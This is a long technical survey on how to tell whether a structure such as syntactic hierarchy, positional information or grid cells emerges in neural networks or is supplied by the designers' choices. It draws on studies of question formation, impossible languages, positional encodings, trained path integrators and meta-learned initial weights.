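The usual test is turning English statements into yes/no questions. For "My walrus does move", a speaker moves the auxiliary (helping verb) "does" to the front. When a sentence has two auxiliaries, a learner could follow either of two rules. The hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, and the linear rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Given "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule produces "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule produces "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" The hierarchical rule depends on treating "my walrus who doesn't sing" as one unit, while the linear rule needs only the order of the words.

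The rules often give the same result. In "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", the first auxiliary is also the main verb's auxiliary. A network that has seen only questions formed from such sentences has no direct evidence favoring either rule, so its answer about the walrus that doesn't sing reveals its inductive bias. Noam Chomsky argued that children are in the same position, since they rarely hear sentences that distinguish the rules. Yet they all learn the hierarchical rule, so he concluded that the bias toward it is innate. This is the classic example of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

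McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, ran this test on recurrent networks that read a statement and wrote out the question. They scored how often the question began with the main verb's auxiliary. Since most networks almost always chose one of the two auxiliaries, a score near zero means the network followed the linear rule. In a second task, the networks put past-tense sentences into the present tense. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should become "swims" to agree with "zebra", but a network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will write "swim".

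| Network | Questions: hierarchical answers | Tense: hierarchical answers |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2% | 4% |
| GRU (a relative of the LSTM) with location-based attention | 78% | 0% |
| LSTM variant designed to form its own trees | 5% | 5% |
| Tree-structured network, given correct parse trees | 99% | 94% |
| Tree-structured network, given incorrect trees | 5% | 7% |
| GRU, given the correct parse as brackets in the text | 35% | 0% |

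These are medians over 100 training runs. Only the network that computed along correct parse trees followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. The GRU's 78% on questions doesn't show a general preference for hierarchy, because the preference disappeared on the other task. The controls in the two bottom rows show that neither a tree-shaped network nor the parse information was enough without the other.

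When McCoy and colleagues trained the tree-structured network on questions that followed the linear rule, it learned that rule perfectly. The trees therefore acted as an inductive bias that clear evidence could override.

Kuncoro and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (2018). Plain LSTMs learned to make verbs agree with distant subjects once they were large enough. Adding syntactic information to the input did not help. Recurrent neural network grammars, which build a parse tree as they generate a sentence, did better than the plain LSTMs.

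McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalisation may require a built-in syntactic structure, at least for a learner that has only text. They have good evidence that correct trees are sufficient. They inferred that built-in structure may be necessary because models without it failed to generalise this way, but later researchers found training methods that let such models succeed.

### How the verdict changed

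Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, asked whether ordinary text could supply the bias. They took BERT, a transformer already trained to fill in missing words in a large amount of text, and trained it further to classify sentences. The training examples fitted both a hierarchical and a linear rule. They then tested it on pairs of sentences that distinguished the two rules. Random guessing would get both sentences of a pair right 25% of the time.

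On questions, all 20 training runs scored above 99%. On a task about words like "himself", which must match the right noun, the median score was over 92%. The most informative task was detecting whether the verb in a relative clause (such as "who sang arias") was in the past tense. This is an arbitrary way to sort sentences, so BERT is unlikely to have learned it from text beforehand, yet the median was above 99%. The exception was a task about words like "any", which usually need a negation such as "won't", where the median was close to zero and the best run reached only 32%.

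BERT could have passed three tests through a surface cue that happened to give the right answers. Warstadt and Bowman estimate the probability of this at about 5%, assuming that an arbitrary cue has a one-in-four chance of matching the hierarchical rule on each task. They also assume that the tasks are independent, which is generous when the same network does all of them. They did not test BERT's architecture without its earlier training, so they could not tell whether the bias came from the text or from the architecture.

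In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) found that transformers strongly preferred the linear rule, and they saw no evidence that the architecture had a useful syntactic bias. They attributed the success of large language models to their massive training sets. This was another failure by models without built-in structure, but it happened partly because training ended too soon.

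Researchers usually stop training when a network no longer improves on the kinds of sentence it is trained on. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained theirs for 300,000 steps, far beyond that point. With the best number of layers, average accuracy on the deciding questions rose from under 40% at the usual stopping point to nearly 90%, and on the tense task from under 50% to nearly 80%. This is the same delayed generalisation that Yildirim studied in modular addition. Very shallow and very deep networks rarely succeeded, and the earlier studies had used either one to three layers or twelve.

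In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) were the first to point out another difference. The earlier transformers had learned to predict only the question, given the statement, while Murty's had learned to predict every word of both. If a statement and question together contain 21 words and symbols, the first method trains the network to predict the last 10 and the second trains it to predict all 21.

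To see whether this mattered, Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers from scratch with five training objectives on five tasks, including German questions and the passive voice. Nearly all the models mastered the familiar kinds of sentence. Only the standard language-modelling objective, predicting every word, consistently led to hierarchical generalisation on all the tasks. On English questions, models trained this way averaged about 75% over five runs, and some runs reached 100%. Training for just as long with the older objective did not work, nor did changing the network's depth, width or number of attention heads. So the early stopping that Murty and colleagues blamed was only part of the explanation.

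The objective that came closest to the standard one used the same kind of network but counted only its errors on the question. It reached 60% with 12 layers, and three of its five runs were perfect. It could match the standard objective on German questions and the passive.

A plain GRU, the kind of recurrent network that had failed without trees in 2020, also generalised hierarchically on English questions when trained with the standard objective of predicting every word, but not when trained to predict only the question. A parse tree therefore does not have to be built in for this task, and the transformer results show the same for the tense task. The earlier failures came from particular combinations of objective, training time and depth. In the 2020 study, one design's score also ranged from 17% to 90% across runs that differed only in their random starting point.

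### What the successful networks contain

Transformers trained without a built-in tree still developed something like one. Murty and colleagues measured how closely a computation that follows a tree could reproduce each transformer's internal activity. The match improved during training and was closest in networks of the most successful depth. The best-fitting trees also came to resemble the correct parses.

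But they did so even in networks that never learned to generalise. Like the one-layer Othello network, these networks may contain a structure that their answers do not depend on. The measurements also show only a correlation, since Murty and colleagues did not disturb the tree-like activity to see whether the answers changed.

Ahuja and colleagues intervened by switching off selected attention heads without changing any other weights. They took a transformer partway through training, when it gave the hierarchical answer only 30% of the time. With one set of heads switched off, the remaining subnetwork gave that answer 100% of the time. With a different set switched off, it never gave that answer but still did perfectly on familiar sentences, as the linear rule would. They could still find both subnetworks late in training, after the full network had largely switched to hierarchical answers.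 Selecting heads in untrained networks produced neither, so the selection procedure alone did not create them.

The two rules coexisted because the data fitted both. When the researchers supplemented the original 100,000 examples with 10,000 that fitted only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find the linear subnetwork. Networks with a single attention head per layer gave hierarchical answers about 70% of the time, but on average the search found neither subnetwork in them. These networks may use some third method, or the search may be unsuited to networks with so few heads to switch off.

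Why would a network without trees come to favour the hierarchical rule at all? Ahuja and colleagues suggest that it gives the simplest description of the whole training set, even though the linear rule looks simpler for any one question. They compared hand-written grammars by the probability of each grammar G given the data D:

$$p(G \mid D) \propto p(D \mid G)\, p(G)$$

The first factor measures how well the grammar fits the data, and the second is larger for grammars with fewer categories and rules. The task was a simpler one in which the verb has to agree with its subject. For a dataset with 120 sentence patterns, the hierarchical grammar needed 38 rules and the linear one 63. The linear grammar fitted slightly better, but the hierarchical grammar had a clearly higher overall log-probability, −1006 against −1235. With only 12 patterns, a very crude grammar that lets any type of word follow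 any other scored higher than both.

Consistent with this, transformers trained on the varied data generalised hierarchically, while those trained on the 12 patterns showed no preference. Two datasets are weak evidence for a general theory, but they suggest that the useful bias is towards compact descriptions of varied data. A designer who builds in a parse tree may be adding structure that a network with this more general bias can learn.

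### Do networks learn language as people do?

These results don't show that children learn grammar the same way. Warstadt and Bowman point out that BERT learned from far more words than a child hears, and Murty and colleagues did not vary the amount of data.

There is little sign yet that building in grammar closes this gap. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) notes that earlier tree-based successes relied on parse trees labelled by experts, which children do not receive, and judges one alternative, the Tree Transformer, ineffective. A 2025 study by McCoy and Griffiths tried to give networks a prior bias towards human-like languages. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025) says this did not make the networks much more data-efficient, though Bowers has criticised McCoy and Griffiths's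 study.

The same two researchers had earlier tested whether networks share human limits. In *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2020), they trained LSTMs on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia, altered in ways found in no human language. In one version, a marker appeared at a random point in each sentence and the rest of the sentence ran backwards. In another, a random word appeared 23 times in a row before the sentence resumed. In a third, a fixed random code changed every word after the marker into a different word. The networks then had to choose between singular and plural verbs.

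| Training text | Correct verb |
|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 79.3% |
| Partly reversed | 79.3% |
| One word repeated 23 times | 73.2% |
| Words swapped by a code | 75.6% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, although with only a handful of runs per language, a drop of a few points could easily go undetected. Mitchell and Bowers conclude that the networks have no bias towards the structures of human language and learn in a substantially different way from people. They cite a brain-imaging study in which German speakers learned unnatural rules alongside real Italian and Japanese grammar. The speakers mastered the unnatural rules, but responded more slowly and with a different pattern of activity in Broca's area, a brain region associated with language. So adults may still be able to learn a rule that this debate calls "impossible", if they treat it as a puzzle.

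Chomsky and two co-authors cited the 2020 study in the *New York Times* when they wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested that claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by training GPT-2, a small transformer, on English and on more than a dozen altered versions of it. They tracked each model's perplexity during training. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it had 20 equally likely options.

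GPT-2 did best on ordinary English and worst on sentences in random order. It also had trouble when an arbitrary rule reordered all sentences of the same length in the same way. Shuffling words only within small groups did less damage, and reversing sentences did very little. In another set of languages, the singular or plural marking of a verb appeared four words or word-pieces after the verb. GPT-2 learned these counting rules, but more slowly and less well than when the marking came directly after the verb. Researchers swapped internal activity between singular and plural sentences and found that the models handled agreement in much the same way in all these languages.

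Kallini and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is biased towards information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to be close together. This would explain why reversal, which keeps neighbours together, is so much easier than a full shuffle.

Bowers and Mitchell reply that the hardest languages were random or more complex, so any learner would find them difficult, and that GPT-2 learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. They are right about the random order, which destroys information that no learner could recover. But the fixed reordering is reversible, so a model that had fully mastered the rule could predict the text as well as English. GPT-2's difficulty with it therefore reveals something about the model's biases, though perhaps only that it has trouble learning a separate arbitrary rule for every sentence length.

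The two sides also argue against different universal claims, both of which seem to be false. A single impossible language that GPT-2 learns less easily than English refutes the claim that it learns all languages equally easily, while one that it learns just as easily as English refutes the claim that it has the same limits as people.

Extending the comparison to more languages has given mixed results. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, used the same method on nine languages and found that GPT-2 usually learned the impossible version as easily as the real one, and sometimes more easily. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, found an advantage for real languages in most settings, though it weakened for some local shuffles. Both studies found that GPT-2 does not cleanly separate real languages as a group from impossible ones.

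Researchers dispute the choice of impossible languages. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls Kallini's ranking of them arbitrary, because no count of broken rules supports it. In the title of a 2025 reply, cited in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025), Tim Hunter objects that Kallini's study does not compare impossible languages with ones based on constituents (phrases that act as units). In the counting languages, for example, a marker placed directly after the verb is as easy to describe by position as one placed four words later, so comparing the two does not test counting against phrase structure.

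### Leaving out word order

Transformers have one removable component that concerns language, the one that represents word order. An attention layer computes weighted averages of its tokens, which do not depend on the tokens' order. Without further help, it could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Designers therefore add positional encodings. Some are learned or made of sine and cosine waves, as in vision transformers. Another method, ALiBi, reduces attention between tokens in proportion to their distance. Rotary encodings, now the usual choice, rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position.

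*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) compares models trained with and without positional encodings. The first two columns of the table are for ordinary language models, which predict the next word. The last column is for masked models like BERT, which fill in gaps using the words on both sides. Lower perplexity is better.

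| Positional encoding | Next word, Wikipedia | Next word, the Pile (mixed text) | Masked words, the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.97 | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned | 20.42 | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sine and cosine waves | 20.16 | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 19.71 | 12.51 | 4.00 |

Positional encodings improved next-word prediction only slightly, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Models without them still contained information about position, which Haviv and colleagues tested by training probes to predict each token's position from the internal activity. The first layer contained no such information, but by the middle layers the probes did about as well as on a model with learned encodings. The model without encodings also used word order. When the researchers shuffled the words before the one it had to predict, its average loss rose from about 4 to about 11.

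Their explanation is the causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones so that the model cannot look at the answer. The first token can attend only to itself, the second to two tokens, and the hundredth to a hundred. Suppose the first token carries the value 1 and all the others carry 0, and an attention head averages everything it can reach. At position i, the result is

$$\frac{1 + 0 + \dots + 0}{i} = \frac{1}{i}$$

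which gives the position exactly. This example shows that the mask can supply positions, not that trained models calculate them this way. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) proposes a different route, through the similarity of nearby tokens' internal representations.

Masked models fail without positional encodings because they have no causal mask. With neither, reordering the other words cannot change the prediction for a gap, however long the model trains. This failure therefore does not depend on the training recipe, unlike the failures on English questions. A transformer that has to use word order needs some built-in source of it, such as a positional encoding or a causal mask. The successful models in the table all had a causal mask.

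### Needed for learning or for running

Most leave-out tests either include the structure throughout training or omit it throughout. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, removed it partway through. They trained a model of about half a billion parameters with rotary position encodings, deleted the encodings at different points and continued training, keeping the total at 16 billion tokens each time.

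| Encodings present for | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| None of the training | 23.77 |
| The first half | 22.42 |
| The first seven-eighths | 21.73 |
| All of the training | 21.72 |

The encodings are not necessary in the finished model, which predicts text equally well after they are removed. Having them for most of the training helped the model reach that level within the training budget. They are not strictly necessary for learning either, because the model that never had them still learned, though less well in the same time. Whether it would catch up with more training is unknown.

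Gelberg and colleagues trace the slower learning to the start of training, when all the token vectors are nearly alike. Attention then spreads almost evenly, and nothing pushes a head to favour, say, the previous word. They prove this for transformers without encodings. Let ε bound how far the token vectors initially differ from their running average, let A measure how strongly a head favours particular positions, and let W be the weights that control its attention. Then, for a small enough ε and with high probability,

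$$|A| \le C_1 \varepsilon, \qquad \left\lVert \frac{\partial A}{\partial W} \right\rVert \le C_2 \varepsilon$$

where C₁ and C₂ do not depend on the length of the text. The second bound limits how quickly training can create a preference for particular positions. With rotary encodings, a head has such preferences from the start, even if every token is identical. The researchers' measurements agree, with much weaker training signals for attending to the current or previous token when there are no encodings. The theorem covers only the start of training, so it explains a delay and not a permanent limit.

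The model needed some further training after the encodings were removed, so an ablation alone could have made them look necessary. But someone who examined only the final model could not tell that the encodings had helped it learn. The same could be true of grammar, and researchers could test this by training a network with parse trees and removing them near the end.

Removing the encodings also helps a model handle texts longer than those in training, where rotary encodings produce unfamiliar angles. Gelberg and colleagues removed the encodings from SmolLM, a small model already trained on 600 billion tokens. After further training on less than 1% as many tokens, it recovered over 95% of its performance on standard tests. They then hid a number in texts twice as long as those it had trained on. The original model never found the number, but with the best method of adjusting its rotary encodings,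 it did so 48% of the time. The model without encodings found it 75% of the time, after the researchers had tuned a single setting that sharpens attention on longer texts.

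## When the structure enters unnoticed: grid cells and the choice of training target

A leave-out test is reliable only to the extent that the structure is really absent. Researchers who remove a structure from the architecture still have to choose a training target, a loss, a dataset and starting weights, and any of these can put the structure back. The structure then seems to have emerged from training, although the designers supplied it. The longest dispute of this kind is about grid cells.

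### Grid-like units in trained networks

As a rat crosses a room, each of its grid cells fires at points that form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Researchers call the pattern hexagonal because each point has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex and form groups called modules. Cells in a module have the same spacing between firing points, and this spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next. The nearby hippocampus contains place cells, which each fire at one or a few locations.

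Many neuroscientists think grid cells serve path integration (tracking position from one's own movements), but direct evidence is scarce. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the difficulty of separating grid cells from the rest of the entorhinal cortex. Training artificial networks to path integrate offered another way to study the link.

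In *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a recurrent network of 100 units to output a simulated animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction. Some units became active at regularly spaced locations, although nothing in the input was periodic. Others responded along walls, and these appeared earlier in training, much as border cells mature before grid cells in young rats. Cueva and Wei concluded that such cells "may be a natural solution for representing space efficiently" in a circuit with recurrent connections. But the network's lattices were rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones, whereas real grid cells usually form triangular lattices even in a square box.

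A few months later Andrea Banino and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, reported hexagonal patterns in *Nature*. Their network had to output the activity of simulated place cells, each with a bump of activity around its own location. They wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". (Sorscher and colleagues later found that the units in this network scored no higher for hexagonal regularity than smoothed random noise.)

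The argument from these results was that evolution and gradient descent had apparently arrived at the same odd pattern with only the task in common, so the task must require it. Wijmans and colleagues reasoned similarly about maps, though their blind agents learned from a reward and had no training target that described space.

### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, asked how often a network that learns to path integrate also develops grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, varying the architecture, the optimiser, the activation function and the form of the target. A network counted as having learned to path integrate if its position error was under 10 centimetres. It counted as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit exceeded a threshold on the usual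 grid score, which measures six-fold symmetry.

Most of the networks learned to path integrate, and few had even one such unit. This proportion depends on which settings the researchers sampled, so it doesn't apply to networks in general. But they concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells in earlier papers, which should have made grid cells more common.

The form of the target made most of the difference.

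| What the network had to output | Lattices in the hidden units? |
|---|---|
| x and y coordinates | No |
| Distance and angle | No |
| Place cells with plain Gaussian bumps | No |
| Place cells with a difference of two Gaussians | Rarely, within a narrow range of settings |
| Place cells with a difference of softmaxes | Yes, at suitable widths |
| The same, with varied widths and several bumps per cell | No |

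A softmax rescales a set of numbers so that they are positive and add up to one. A difference of softmaxes is a narrow bump minus a broad bump with the same total, which leaves a positive centre inside a negative ring, or surround. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, real place cells have no such surround, and they vary in width and number of bumps. Networks trained on the more realistic targets in the last row estimated position as accurately as those trained on the uniform targets.

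The papers that reported hexagonal grids described their training target as a difference of two Gaussians of equal height, but their code used softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as described, no grids formed.

Cueva and Wei got lattices with plain coordinates as the training target, so a surround in the target cannot explain their result. Their loss also penalised high activity, and they added noise to the units. The penalty, the noise and the arena walls could each have contributed, and finding out would require a separate test that leaves out each one.

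### How a target can carry the answer

Sorscher and colleagues themselves largely explained why a negative ring around each bump produces a lattice in a different layer, and both sides use their explanation.

The network computes its output by taking weighted sums of its hidden units. A hidden unit is therefore useful if its firing map, the pattern of its activity across the arena, helps to rebuild the target maps. Write P_i(x) for the activity that the designer assigns to place cell i at position x. The similarity of the target at two positions x and x′ is

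$$\Sigma(x, x') = \sum_i P_i(x)\, P_i(x')$$

If a single hidden unit has firing map g, with its overall size fixed, the most useful map is the one that maximises

$$g^\top \Sigma\, g$$

If all the target bumps have the same shape and cover the arena evenly, Σ depends only on the displacement between two positions, and the candidates for g are waves, stripes of high and low activity that cross the arena. The usefulness of a wave with spatial frequency k is the square of p̃(k), the amount of that wave in a single target bump. The designer's choice of bump therefore determines which wave is most useful.

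Compare a plain bump of width σ with one that has a surround of width 2σ, both scaled so that each Gaussian has a total of one. The amounts of each wave are

$$\tilde p_{\text{plain}}(k) = e^{-\sigma^2 k^2/2}, \qquad \tilde p_{\text{surround}}(k) = e^{-\sigma^2 k^2/2} - e^{-2\sigma^2 k^2}$$

| Frequency (σk) | Plain bump | Bump with surround |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat, no wave) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
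| 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With the plain bump, the dominant pattern is flat and has no period. Subtracting the surround removes the flat pattern and leaves a peak near σk = 0.96, which is a wavelength of about 6.5σ, or 78 centimetres for bumps 12 centimetres wide. Wider bumps give longer waves, and in the trained networks the grid spacing did increase with the width of the target bumps. The programmer therefore sets the spacing by setting the width, so the spacing cannot count as a prediction about the brain.

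This still gives only stripes. Waves of the winning length are equally useful in every direction, and so are mixtures of them, so without further constraints networks learn irregular mixtures. But if activity cannot be negative, mixtures with shallow troughs have an advantage. Two waves at right angles add up to peaks of height 2 and troughs of depth 2. Three waves at 60 degrees to each other, suitably aligned, have peaks of height 3 and troughs of depth only 1.5, and their peaks lie on a triangular lattice. Sorscher and colleagues proved that a penalty on negative activity favours this combination.

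The argument doesn't involve the animal's movement. Sorscher and colleagues trained a feedforward network that did no path integration, and it formed hexagonal patterns under the same conditions as their recurrent networks. They acknowledge that the presence of grid cells therefore doesn't imply that a network does path integration.

An earlier study also found that the output encoding matters. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, used a network like Banino's and got hexagonal patterns only when they combined a low learning rate with strict gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each training adjustment). Other combinations gave four-sided lattices. When they placed the simulated place cells in only part of the room, the network still reached a very low error but had no apparent grid, which is a counterexample to the idea that the task requires one.

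### The reply

Ben Sorscher and colleagues answered in November 2022 with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) present its main points and rebut them in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*.

The reply objected to the suggestion that the earlier work had relied on "non-transparent fine-tuning". It argued that the theory of waves and surrounds already explained when grids appear and when they don't. On this view, the theory predicts that networks trained on unsuitable targets won't form grids, so thousands of such networks don't refute it. The reply also disputed how delicate the result is. It reported that networks trained on a difference of softmaxes formed grids at bump widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, using 4,096 units where the critics had used 1,024. It also argued that even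 plain Gaussian targets can produce lattices with the right settings, and included new code that produced square ones.

Sorscher and colleagues made the fuller positive case in a 2023 paper. They trained three quite different architectures and found the same pattern in all of them. Broad place cells without a surround gave square grids, a surround gave irregular patterns, and a surround with non-negative activity gave hexagons. Removing the units with the highest grid scores from a trained network damaged its path integration much more than removing those with the lowest. So these networks use their grid cells, but that doesn't show that a network trained without them would need any.

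Schaeffer and colleagues accepted little of this. They reran the bump-width test with 4,096 units and a wider range of widths, 8 to 20 centimetres, and found the grids as sensitive to width as before. The new code for Gaussian targets used a more complex architecture that randomly silenced half of the relevant units during training. Reducing or removing this silencing, or changing the learning rate or the optimiser, made the lattices disappear without harming path integration. They also found that meeting the theory's conditions did not guarantee grids. Of 1,086 runs with difference-of-Gaussian targets inside the region where the theory allows grids, one matched the softmax networks, and two other runs with the same settings but different random starts did not.

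The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Sorscher and colleagues have established that a particular kind of target, combined with non-negative activity, can produce hexagonal grids in several architectures, and they explain well why this happens. Schaeffer and colleagues have established that path integration alone does not produce them. Their networks with coordinate targets track position to within 10 centimetres and have no grid cells, so the task does not require grid cells. Sorscher and colleagues do not dispute this in their reply, and their theory implies it.

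Researchers still disagree about how wide the range of suitable targets is, and whether "networks trained to path integrate develop grid cells" is a fair summary. The 2023 paper's short description calls centre-surround outputs essential, but its first highlight mentions only path integration and non-negative firing. A reader who reads only that highlight will draw the wrong conclusion about what the task requires.

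Why the brain has grid cells is a separate question. If place cells had surrounds, the training target would be a reasonable model of the brain, and the networks' grids would be informative about it. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) concludes that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in the trained networks. A rat's task may also be harder than the simulated one. Theoretical work suggests that a grid code can cover an enormous range and correct errors, but neither ability matters much in a 2.2-metre box with noiseless units. A network that had to cover kilometres with unreliable neurons might need grid cells.

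### Grid cells without place-cell targets

Since then, several groups have dropped the place-cell target and stated their requirements openly. Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, required that each movement change the representation in the same way wherever the animal is. For a movement Δx there must be one matrix T such that, at every position x,

$$g(x + \Delta x) = T(\Delta x)\, g(x)$$

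They also required activity to be bounded and never negative, and positions far apart to have clearly different representations. The best solution under these constraints was several modules of hexagonal grid cells, which the networks with place-cell targets had not produced. The designers still chose the constraints, but none of them contains a lattice, so this result is more informative about what is sufficient.

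A model from May 2026 was trained without any target that refers to position. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, trained a recurrent network of 2,048 units to predict what an animal will sense next from noisy, partly hidden sensations and the animal's own turning and speed. Half of the units received these inputs directly. The network also had to obey Dale's law, under which each neuron either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits them all. After training, 58 units met the criterion for grid cells, most of which received no direct input, and 307 met the criterion for place cells.

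The researchers then changed one ingredient at a time and retrained the network.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No Dale's law | Grid cells fall from 58 to 3 |
| Each unit can learn a constant offset to its input | No grid cells; place cells remain |
| Movement given in compass directions | Both kinds remain |
| No movement signal | Both kinds remain |

Wang and colleagues think the learned offset matters because it can lower a unit's activity without inhibition from other units. The last row also suggests that grid-like units do not depend on an explicit path-integration task, although the network could infer its movement from changes in its sensory input.

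The drop from 58 to 3 grid cells needs repeating, because chance could account for a good part of it if each figure comes from a single run. Across ten random starts, the full model averaged 30 grid cells with a standard deviation of 19, so 58 was a high result and 3 is only about 1.4 standard deviations below the average. The paper also reports that the two cell types coexist across 1,000 training configurations, but that sweep used a grid-score threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.3. On the original network, this change alone raises the count from 58 to 542. Because smoothed noise scored so well compared with Banino's units, counts at such a low threshold are meaningful only alongside a noise baseline.

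Even if the drop holds up, it shows only what this recipe needs to produce grid cells. To learn whether the task needs them, one would compare how well the networks with 58 and with 3 grid cells predict the next sensation. The structure may also have entered through the simulated sensations, which serve as both the data and the training target, because the researchers generated them so that nearby locations feel similar.

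Path integration may constrain something more abstract than the lattice, namely the set of states the whole population can take. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Principle of Isomorphism* that, under assumptions including that the code has no edges, these states must form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, because movements add up to the same result in any order and firing rates have a limit. But when they built a torus into a network, hexagonal firing appeared only if the torus was of intermediate size. So a torus could be necessary under those assumptions while hexagons are not. The assumption about edges is strong, because a network that only ever has to work inside a box could represent the box as a flat patch.

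### Bias in the initial weights

A structure can also enter through the initial weights, before training starts. The usual comparison between, say, a convolutional network and a plain MLP rests on the assumption that the MLP lacks the convolutional bias. This is reasonable when both start from random weights, but initial weights chosen another way can carry the same bias.

Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how much. They used meta-learning, which searches for starting weights from which a network can learn any of a family of tasks quickly. Their version looks for starting weights θ and step sizes α that make a single training step as effective as possible:

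$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \odot \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

Here L_train is the error on the few examples of a new task, and ⊙ means that each weight has its own step size. The search minimises the error of the adjusted weights θ′ on other examples of the same task, averaged over many tasks.

They meta-trained 430 models across four architectures. In one family of tasks, the models had to learn a rule such as "red and small" from pictures of objects that vary in colour, shape, size and pattern. These are the accuracies after ten examples.

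| Architecture | Random start, 200 training steps | Meta-learned start, 1 step |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 77.5% | 93.5% |
| Convolutional network | 84.2% | 93.7% |
| LSTM | 81.8% | 94.6% |
| Transformer | 80.7% | 94.3% |

The convolutional network led the MLP by 6.7 points from random weights, but by only 0.2 points with meta-learned weights. Nobody had added convolution to the MLP, but its starting weights and step sizes now held what it needed for these tasks. A learner can therefore have a structure that its architecture lacks.

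This worked best when the new tasks came from the same family as the old ones. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained networks on modular arithmetic with odd moduli and tested them on even ones. With 20 examples presented as images, the LSTM's error rose from 0.12 to 0.87. All four architectures failed on tasks far from their meta-training. Some differences between architectures remained, and those that did well from random weights also tended to meta-train more effectively.

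Ordinary pre-training raises the same problem. When a pre-trained network succeeds without a built-in structure, this shows that a designer doesn't need to supply the structure for the final stage of training. But the network may have learned the bias from the earlier data, as BERT may have before Warstadt and Bowman tested it.

### Where to look

Before concluding that a structure emerged by itself, researchers can check six places where it may have entered.

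- **Target.** Train on a plainer encoding of the same answer, such as coordinates instead of place cells. Also fit a simple network to the target without the task, and see whether the structure appears anyway.
- **Loss.** Remove each penalty in turn, including limits on activity or on negative values.
- **Data.** Change the statistics of the input. Cueva and Wei's lattices changed with the shape of the arena.
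- **Augmentation.** Train without it. The large MLPs that Bachmann and colleagues trained on images developed local filters only with augmentation.
- **Initial weights.** Start again from random weights, or find out what the earlier training contained.
- **Hyperparameter selection.** Choose the learning rate, widths and other settings by performance on the task, then count the structure in every run. Someone who keeps adjusting the settings until grid cells appear has made grid cells part of the training objective, even if the loss never mentions them.

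## Preventing the structure from forming during training

If a network learns a structure that its designers left out, omitting it doesn't test whether the task requires it. The blind navigation agents had no map module but learned map-like memories anyway, so we can't tell from their success whether a blind agent could navigate without such a memory. To find out, researchers have to run a suppression test, in which they stop the structure from forming and check whether the network still learns the task. They usually stop it by changing the loss, either adding a penalty for the structure or removing the reward for using it.

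### Why ablation is not enough

Removing the structure from a trained network takes less compute than training a network without it. But as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, the ablated network developed with the structure in place. Ablation therefore shows what happens when the network loses the structure, but not whether the network had to learn it.

Ablation can make a part look less important than it is, because the network may hold copies of it. If two neurons carry the same signal and either is enough, removing one changes nothing. A researcher who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that the signal doesn't matter.

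Removing a part from a trained network can also make the part look more important than it is. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 for every input and the next layer subtracts 5. Together they contribute nothing, but setting the neuron to zero leaves every later value 5 too low and may make the network's answer wrong. Researchers can avoid this error by replacing the neuron's output with its average rather than zero, but less obvious dependencies remain. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, warn that a component can seem essential only because it is entangled with the rest of the network.

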